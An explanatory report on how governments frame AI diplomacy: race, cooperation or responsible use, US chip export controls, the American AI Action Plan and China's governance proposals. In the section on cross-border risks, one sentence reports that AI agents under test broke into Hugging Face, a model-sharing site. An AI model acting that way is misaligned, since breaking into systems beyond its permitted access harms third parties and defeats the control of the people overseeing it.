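# Cooperation and competition in state diplomacy on AI, and the language of "responsible application"

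## How governments describe AI development: a race, a common project, or a matter of responsible use

Governments conduct diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI) through talks, joint declarations, trade restrictions and agreements. They mainly describe AI as a race that some country will win, a common project whose benefits and rules all countries should share, or a technology that rivals may compete to build so long as they use it responsibly. Most governments use more than one of these descriptions.

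*AI Diplomacy*, a web page by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI development as both a competition and a common project. It opens by stating that "competition among nations in this field is intensifying" because AI now directly affects national power. The next sentence describes Japan's cooperation with "like-minded countries" and the Global South to create "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and adds that Japan wants its AI businesses to expand abroad. These partners are friends and possible customers, so Japan can cooperate with them while competing against other countries.

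### Describing, promising and doing

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some responses look natural and others unreasonable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the non-profit organisation 80,000 Hours. The comparison with the Soviet satellite of 1957 makes it seem natural to spend more, move faster, and tighten export controls, the government limits on selling goods abroad that in this field mainly concern advanced AI chips. An official who saw the same release as a contribution to a shared science might have proposed joint testing, which sounds naive if the release is a Sputnik moment.

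How a government describes AI can differ from what it promises other governments and from what it does, as US policy showed in the autumn of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a system for their governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that in November, in the same week as a summit in Shenzhen where the two presidents planned to meet again, Washington moved to close a loophole that let Chinese firms rent overseas data centres full of chips from the American company Nvidia. Either the alert system or the chip rules, taken alone, would give a misleading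 picture of the relationship.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, argues that every major government professes support for "responsible AI" but, because each thinks of AI as an arms race, concrete constraints are systematically "deferred, diluted, or displaced". The article calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice". It is easy to document that governments profess more than they enact, but harder to show that the race frame is the reason. A government may also put off regulation because its companies object, or because it does not yet know what to regulate.

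### Building AI and using it

Developing AI means acquiring chips, training models and raising what those models can do. Applying AI means putting a model to work somewhere: in a hospital, a bank, a missile battery. Rivals find it easier to agree about application, and the reason lies in what each kind of agreement would cost them. A state that accepts a limit on training may fall behind if the other side cheats, and it may not catch up again. A state that accepts a rule on use keeps its chips, its researchers and its place in the rankings. (For the same reason such a rule restrains less. The capability is still there on the day a government decides to break its word.)

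Agreements on use can also start in fields where both sides gain. *Moving beyond competition*, a University of Cambridge policy paper by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, objects to the "zero-sum narrative" around AI, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It proposes that governments stop waiting for agreement on broad principles and cooperate field by field, starting with farming, education, health care, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity. It argues that success there could later carry over to harder matters. The paper bases its proposal on 714 policy documents that four international organisations issued between 2016 and March 2024, and finds the organisations' approaches complementary. But 508 of those documents come from NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. China belongs to neither, so the finding is better evidence about allies than about rivals.

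The line between building and using AI is also blurred, since testing a finished model before its release falls somewhere in between. "Application" itself covers both crop forecasts, on which nearly everyone can agree, and autonomous weapons, which are among the hardest subjects because states have the most to lose by holding back. According to the survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system, but that it could contain an arms race in military applications.

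### The three descriptions

In the race frame, AI development is a contest between states with a winner and losers. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts". If the lead is counted in months, any measure that delays development by a month needs a justification.

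Governments that use the cooperation frame describe AI development as a common project whose benefits and rules all states should share. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus its first resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with 123 countries as co-sponsors. A second resolution in July, on helping countries build their own AI capacity, had 145 co-sponsors. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists China and the G7 states, including the United States, among the sponsors of both.

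Responsible application is the idea that states should agree on how AI is used, regardless of who builds it or how fast. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, apply this idea to armed forces. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to it on 10 November 2026, when he said that Washington and Beijing expected to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He was speaking of a new dialogue on "superintelligence", which usually means AI far beyond human ability in most fields but is now the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. In the same speech he told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

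National strategies mix these vocabularies, as ministers do. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) compares such strategies and finds that 65 per cent name international collaboration as an objective and 45 per cent name national security. These shares total 110 per cent, so at least one strategy in ten must name both.

### Three models of rivalry

People who argue about AI diplomacy use three ideas from the study of conflict. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind, even if nobody wanted a contest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so, and to defect if it does not.

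The choice of model matters because the remedies differ. Bessent said that the dialogue with China was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Such dialogue is useful in a security dilemma or a stag hunt, where the harm comes from fear and mistrust. It does little in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that understands its rival perfectly still gains by defecting, and only checks and penalties will change its choice.

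### Who leads in 2026

The United States and China dominate the subject because they have most of what it takes to build advanced AI, and the United States has far more of it than China. The gap is clearest in chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, though that figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may amount to a third of what China has. China's own factories cannot soon fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

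The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller, and analysts dispute its size. American models have led Epoch AI's index since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months and a range of four to fourteen. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, compared scores on a set of tests called LiveBench and in October 2026 put the Chinese shortfall at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *2026 AI Index Report*, describes the gap as "effectively closed".

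These findings conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and the American company Anthropic's scored 83.4, but when strong models score this close together, a two-point difference can still take months to make up. The situation also changes quickly. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported a possible lag of up to nine months.

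China trails the United States in AI spending as well as in chips. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Rhodium Group that puts China's spending on AI infrastructure for the year at $139 billion, and quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Rhodium compares this with roughly $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. The bank Goldman Sachs warns against reading too much into such comparisons. Building is far cheaper in China and the state pays for much of it, so by mid-2025 China already had 60 per cent as much data-centre capacity as the United States, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*. But that figure covers data centres in general, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China has far fewer advanced AI chips to put in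 them.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from all of Europe. Countries without leading models can still supply chips, make policy and convene meetings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, mainly for American designers. By the end of 2025, 95 states had published a national AI strategy and 30 more were preparing one, according to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the main AI summits since 2023, and Japan used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

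### Where the positions part

Much of the argument starts from the factual question of whether there is a race at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contains the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", along with a warning that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese state media also report on the gap, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) presented the 3 per cent figure as news.

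Even if there is a race to develop AI, whether a state benefits from joining it depends on what the winner gets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Some experts expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Others expect humanity to lose control of such a system, so that no state would gain by building it first. A third group expects large economic changes but no decisive advantage for anyone, so that a lead in AI would be worth roughly as much as a lead in any other major industry.

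States that would rather not race need to know whether their rivals have stopped. This requires verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Even physical goods are hard to track. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. A government trying to learn what a rival has trained on those chips, or where its army is using the resulting systems, would have even less evidence than customs records provide.

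Most of the promises governments have made about AI so far include no way to check compliance. Such declarations may still change conduct, by giving officials a standard to cite against their own colleagues or by making a breach embarrassing. They may also record only what the signatories already meant to do, and a resolution that 123 governments are willing to sponsor probably requires little of any of them.

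## The case for winning the AI race

The United States government is the main advocate of framing AI as a race, and it gave its reasons most fully in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, signed the plan's introduction with David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Vice President JD Vance had made much of the same argument to foreign leaders in Paris in February 2025. Kratsios presented it to the UN Security Council that September, and Trump repeated part of it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

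Supporters of winning the AI race argue that AI brings economic and military power, that the leading country will set the standards everyone else uses, and that hostile governments will not hold back. They conclude that rules slowing the United States are dangerous. Several governments accept some of these claims but reject the conclusion.

### Power and standards

*White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Crowdfund Insider, 2025) quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States must win the AI race "to remain the leading economic and military power". *America's AI Action Plan* predicts that AI will produce new drugs, new materials and new ways to harness energy. It also describes computing power as a source of "novel military capabilities" and instructs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how quickly American and rival security services adopt AI.

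The economic half of this claim supports a race less than the military half does. American growth does not require Chinese stagnation, and a drug discovered in one country can cure people in another. Military strength, however, is relative, because a missile defence is worth less once the other side has a better missile. A government that cared only about growth would have reason to build good AI, but little reason to object if other countries had it too.

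The signatories write, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Their reasoning is presumably that a hospital or ministry that builds its systems on American chips and models will find it expensive to switch, and that its suppliers will then design for the same chips and models. They say that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research, and that this gives the models "geostrategic value".

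In this view, standards also carry values. Vance promised in Paris that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Under the plan, a federal testing centre is to check Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

Vance's speech also contains a counterexample. He complained that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, burdens smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs", and that its Digital Services Act similarly burdens American technology companies. Europe produces very few notable models, but its rules apply to American firms because those firms want European customers. The country with the largest AI industry may well set technical standards, such as which chips most software runs on, but legal standards seem to depend at least as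 much on the size of the market.

### Why the leader should refuse limits

These texts contain the least argument for the claim that rivals will not restrain themselves. Vance said in Paris that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He did not name China, but he warned other countries that working with such regimes meant chaining themselves to an "authoritarian master".

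These charges about how governments have behaved so far give good reason to distrust an unchecked promise, but they don't show whether the same governments would keep an agreement that others could check. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. Someone who holds the race view would answer that a speech doesn't commit Xi to anything.

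If the rival will not stop, an agreed rule will slow only the side that obeys it. Vance told the Paris summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He added that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). The White House plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

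Much of this opposition to rules does not depend on having a rival. Vance also argued that restrictions favour large companies and hurt startups and graduate students. He attributed "unparalleled" investment in the United States to its open regulatory environment, and cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in America. By Rhodium Group's count, data-centre investment in the United States alone has already passed that global total. This fits Vance's explanation, but the country's other advantages, including deep capital markets and the world's leading chip designer, could also explain it.

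American officials object even more strongly to rules written by international bodies. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", according to NBC News's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (2025). The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, takes the speech to mean that the United States will lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated the rejection at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". Trump used broader wording in Shenzhen, opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to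 News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

At the same Security Council meeting, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, drew a different conclusion from the race. According to the United Nations transcript, he warned that "Malign actors are racing ahead in developing AI capabilities". He wanted responsible investment in defensive AI, and he also wanted the Security Council to govern AI as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons. He and Kratsios disagree about whether international rules can bind malign actors too, and if they can, the race is a reason to have them.

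### Keeping chips from rivals

On the day Trump told APEC that he opposed anything to control AI, a new American rule on who may use advanced chips came into force. Both fit the race view, which objects to limits that others place on the leader but treats the leader's limits on its rivals as part of its strategy for winning. The White House plan calls denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of both "geostrategic competition and national security".

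The new rule closes a gap in the old ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, already required a licence to ship the most advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips installed in, say, Malaysia. BIS said it wanted to ensure that companies could not get round its restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

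An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China or 21 other restricted countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers a customer that trains models on a restricted company's behalf, and it adds together the capacity of sites that work as one. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the law presumes the exporter knew who they were. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already in place abroad if the data centre later starts renting them to restricted companies.

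The threshold is low. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is nearly 400 times the threshold. The rule still exempts the recommender systems that shops and social media companies use, and it appears to let a Chinese company rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. Chips scattered in this way are of little use for training one very large model, which is probably what Washington most wants to prevent. BIS will also judge licence applications case by case, so how much computing power the rule denies China depends on how many licences officials grant.

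Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report on their purchases. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

The plan would also have officials explore using location features on chips to confirm that the chips are not in "countries of concern". It proposes controls on the components of chip-making machines, since existing controls mostly cover complete machines. Allies are a large part of this because American companies do not make all the machines. The plan calls for allies to copy American controls and not to "backfill", which means selling what American firms are barred from selling. Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan* highlights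 two ways to put pressure on governments that refuse: secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

### Selling American AI to allies

The United States uses controls to keep its technology from rivals, and its exports are supposed to stop other countries from adopting rivals' technology. The White House plan says that the United States must offer its "full AI technology stack", which includes hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to any country willing to join its alliance. The plan warns that if the United States does not meet the demand, these countries will turn to its rivals, which would be "an unforced error".

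Trump signed an order on these exports on the day the White House published the plan, and in October 2025 the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages, the department selects some, and other agencies, including the government's export bank, help complete sales that meet American security requirements. AEI's *Washington Working to Expand AI Globally* approves of the program and notes that the Commerce Department now acts as both "a regulator and promoter of growth". When Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* reviewed the results, many of the agreements with partners were not binding, and enforceable investment commitments had yet to follow.

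This was a change from the Biden administration, which in January 2025 proposed the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, it "sparked backlash from allies and partners". BIS never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the replacement as more targeted and notes that it also drops Biden's control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But after first promoting exports, Trump's administration has moved some way back towards restricting them, and the new rule applies to data centres worldwide.

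### Cooperation on the leader's terms

Supporters of the race are open to cooperation. "America wants to partner with all of you", Vance said in Paris, promising that it would be the "partner of choice". But he said partners should adopt rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, and that America "cannot and will not accept" governments increasing pressure on its technology companies.

The plan is similarly selective. It supports "like-minded nations working together" and calls on allies to help with export controls and with screening synthetic DNA orders to stop people from buying material for dangerous pathogens. It criticises the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies because, it says, too many of their efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies. It also warns against relying solely on treaty bodies for export controls.

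Critics say that allies gain little from this. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the plan treats the rest of the world primarily as a market. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* finds that partners appear in the plan "largely as either potential customers or as obstacles". Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* adds that American hostility to international bodies helps China, which is courting their member countries. The plan does tell American diplomats to argue for American approaches in these bodies, but that is harder when their president rejects a body's authority.

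Supporters reply that most countries cannot build advanced AI, and that buying it from America gives them its benefits without the cost of developing it. Allies also have more leverage than the word "customer" suggests. The White House plan says that America "and its close allies" hold near-monopolies on many parts of chip manufacturing, so American controls on chip-making fail if those allies do not join in.

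Who counts as an ally is less clear. The G7 governments debated what makes a "trusted partner" at their summit in Evian in June 2026. Five months later, the United States took two measures within two days that implied different definitions of an ally. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, committing them all to protect sensitive technologies and strengthen supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

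On 16 November BIS released its chip rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and, apart from certain pre-approved buyers, to the United Arab Emirates. It also excludes Israeli chip designers from "authorized" status, and Holland & Knight warn that those without a separate approval face immediate disruption. At least three of the nine partners therefore came under new restrictions the day after they signed the declaration. Each restriction may be justified, since chips do leak through friendly countries. But in practice Washington decides company by company whom to trust, and it can reverse those decisions.

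### Whether controls help China's chipmakers

The most common objection to the controls is that they help China in the long run. A Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei. If Washington bars it from buying Nvidia's chips, Huawei gains a guaranteed customer, along with the revenue and practice it needs to improve. On this view, the controls give the United States a few years of advantage but create a permanent competitor.

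The short-run evidence so far favours the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, so it is not yet much of a competitor. Supporters can also argue that Beijing was subsidising a domestic chip industry before the controls began in 2022 and would have continued without them. To reduce the remaining risk, they propose controlling the parts of chip-making machines as well as the machines. But Huawei's output could still grow quickly from this low base, so what it will be able to make in ten years remains uncertain.

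The effect of the controls on Chinese models is harder to see. China has far fewer chips than the United States, yet its models have trailed by only months. The gap might have closed without the controls, or chips may matter less than US officials think. Smuggled and rented chips may also have made up part of the difference, in which case the November rule may do more than earlier rules did.

How much the long-run harm matters depends on what one expects AI to become. If the next few years decide which country dominates for good, staying ahead now is well worth facing a permanent competitor in ordinary chips. If AI turns out to be one major industry among others, the harm is serious, because America will have given up a large market and helped to create a rival in it.

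### Whether allies can rely on access

The other serious objection is that allies may not trust American supply. In June 2026 Washington suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models. A supplier can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers at any moment, so a ministry or hospital abroad that relies on one depends on decisions made in Washington. Chips are more secure because the buyer holds them, but under the November rule even chips already in a foreign data centre can come to need American permission. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* argues more generally that policy shifts now challenge America's central position in AI.

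This objection is damaging because it uses the plan's own reasoning. The plan is meant to keep American allies from becoming dependent on rivals' technology, but those allies can ask why they should be any happier to depend on the United States.

Supporters can answer that the alternatives are worse. China's models trail American ones, its chips are scarce, and Vance's warning about an authoritarian master applies to them. That may keep allies buying, though it would not stop them from looking for a way to end their dependence. The plan's passage on open-weight models offers a better answer. According to the plan, many businesses and governments hold data too sensitive to send to the company that runs a closed model. A country that has downloaded an American open-weight model can also keep using it whatever Washington decides later. But under the plan, developers decide whether to publish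 their models, and a government worried about theft by rivals has its own reasons to prefer that the best models stay closed.

### What the lead is for

People who want America to win differ over what it should do with its lead. At one end, some see precaution itself as the mistake. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises the Paris speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation and a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need approval in advance. Although Trump refuses global rules, he said in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that "we have to be very careful" in managing them.

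The plan goes further on safety than either speech. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes research on making them more predictable and easier to control. It also calls for the government to test whether the most powerful models could be used in cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its reason is that America leads, so the dangers in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". The leading country therefore sees each danger first and has some months to prepare a defence.

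Others want the lead because it would let America slow down. If Chinese models are seven months behind, an American developer could spend three of those months testing a dangerous new system and still release it first. A country that is level with its rival, or behind, can't do this. People who hold this view can support both strict chip controls and strict safety rules, because the controls give developers time to follow the rules.

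The two ends of this range agree about chips but disagree about almost everything that follows. When Sacks said that every month counts, he was treating the lead as something to protect. For those who want time for safety, a lead is useful only if someone is willing to shorten it. They would also need to know how large a lead is enough before giving up any of it, and Qian got no clear answer to that question in Washington.

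## The case for open international cooperation

Advocates of open cooperation argue that AI concerns every country, so every country should share in its benefits and have a say in its rules. China makes this case more often than any other government, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, makes a similar one. Many of the arguments are older than China's campaign. *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, a 2021 report from the American think tank Brookings, contains most of them, though it focuses on cooperation among democracies. Several of the arguments are stronger for cooperation among friendly countries than among rivals.

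### Sharing data, people and computing power

Brookings argues that data, computing power, knowledge and talent all become more useful to AI research in larger quantities, so countries that combine them can do more than each could alone. For example, hospitals in ten countries could train a better diagnostic tool for a rare disease by pooling their scans.

The argument for open cooperation is strongest for data and published research, because a country that shares them still has them. Computing power is different because a chip that is training a Brazilian model cannot train a Dutch one at the same time, so its owner gives something up by lending it. The countries with the most chips also need partners least. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 per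 cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Even if all other countries pooled their share, they would have less than China.

Pooling resources can help those countries if their aims are more modest. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", groups of countries that share computing resources and expertise to reduce their dependence on the two leaders. Some joint work can be done without the world's largest data centre. Brazil's AI plan supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative is developing models in African languages and pricing its services in local currencies.

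### Duplicated work

Brookings warns that without cooperation governments will make "competitive and duplicative investments" in AI and each end up worse off. The waste is easiest to see in testing and paperwork. For example, a company that has certified a medical tool in one country may have to pay to certify it again under a slightly different rule in a neighbouring country, and learn little from the second test. The UN panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use around the world. In Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

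Duplication is useful in building models because separate teams try different methods and compete on price. A country with its own model is also less exposed to another suspension like the one Washington imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The argument against duplication therefore supports accepting each other's test results more clearly than building one shared model, although a second laboratory sometimes finds what the first one missed.

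### Common standards

Differing national rules can force a company to build a separate version of its product for each market, and the cost is hardest on small firms. Brookings gives the hypothetical example of a product that combines a language model built in Canada, a video tool trained in Japan and network analysis from France. Its maker could not sell it widely if each component met a different set of rules.

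Governments can make some progress towards common standards without agreeing on politics. At the UN talks in Geneva, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would adopt shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in several languages. Chatham House thinks governments can do this even as tension between the great powers rises, because the steps are technical.

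But a standard usually favors somebody, because the company whose existing design becomes the norm has nothing to change while its competitors have to redesign. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Token diplomacy* that Chinese firms helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance that many developing countries have adopted. China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers supported. The driving rules are encouraging because China's rivals accepted them. Facial recognition is harder because governments all want safe cars but disagree about whether the police should be able to identify everyone in a crowd. A technical standard can settle that question without any debate.

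Brookings proposes "co-opetition", in which governments agree on basic principles and then compete to find the best solutions. It does not ask for identical rules, since countries differ in their laws, economies and priorities.

### Risks that cross borders

Once a developer in one country publishes a model for anyone to download, people in every country can use it, including those who want to write malicious software. Accidents can also cross borders. In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers worldwide share models and data. No government can fully protect its citizens from dangers like these by regulating its own companies.

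The best argument for cooperating with rivals is probably that even a government that dislikes its rival has reason to want the rival's models under control. The UN panel gave a reason to act soon when it reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind.

The argument from shared dangers is weaker as a case for including every country. Very few countries build the most capable models, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the main danger, while one among 150 states that build none would not reduce it. Wide membership matters more for reporting incidents and tracing attacks, since these can begin or do damage anywhere. Shared dangers can also create a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that holds back a risky model takes the whole loss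 itself while every country benefits from its caution.

### Benefits for countries without leading models

The remaining argument is that it seems unfair for countries that did not build the models to have no influence over them, since these countries will still live with the effects on jobs, schools and elections. Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

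Self-interest supports part of the case for cooperation. A company in a rich country gains customers when a poorer country learns to use AI, and Brookings argues that no country can "go it alone" on problems such as climate change and pandemics. But an appeal to duty has little force with a government that doesn't accept the duty, and the countries asking for cooperation have few ways to press for it.

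Sharing finished products would also achieve less than it seems. A free model is of little use to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The UN panel traces the divide to differences in countries' capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. That capacity depends on infrastructure, trained people and competent public agencies, which take years and money to build. A government that promises "access" may be offering a download link or a far more expensive national training programme.

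None of the five arguments settles who should cooperate with whom. Brookings wanted like-minded countries to work together partly because of the dangers it saw in "techno-authoritarian regimes", including China's. A closed group of countries can still gain from shared data and standards, and it can reach agreement more easily. China's diplomacy on AI consists largely of arguing against groups that exclude it.

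### China's version

Xi Jinping presented China's position in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN then asked the secretary-general to circulate the text as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It calls on countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies under open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and it opposes disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not mention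 the United States, but American export controls plainly fit the last phrase.

Other parts of the Initiative would be familiar to Western regulators. China calls for tests and assessments based on how risky a system is, for AI that "always remains under human control", and for technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. It opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs, and asks major powers in particular to be prudent about military AI. It also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

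Openness can conflict with control because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and so cannot stop a criminal group from using the model. The Initiative calls for open release and for countries to work together against misuse by terrorists, but it does not explain what a developer should do when a model is capable enough to help terrorists.

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan "Winning the Race", Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai. The same day, China published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan covering computing infrastructure, data, energy, standards, safety and help for developing countries. In it, China backed the scientific panel and global dialogue that the UN General Assembly created a month later. According to CGTN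 (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, China has presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's wish to narrow the "digital and intelligent divide". Xi repeated the proposal at the 2025 APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions.

Chinese officials have since rejected describing AI development as a race. Asked about the global AI race in June 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should not be owned by major countries, "still less dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). She said China wanted an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment" for developing it.

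### China's reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 several American technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, publicly called for slower AI development. Amodei also described China's AI as a threat to American national security. According to the state-run newspaper Global Times, another foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was asked about these statements on 14 September and warned against "threat narratives" and "malicious competition", which he said would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody.

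A day later he gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). AI was developing at "incredible speed", he said, so governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep it from getting out of control. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He also said Chinese authorities had just released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated list of risks and recommended countermeasures.

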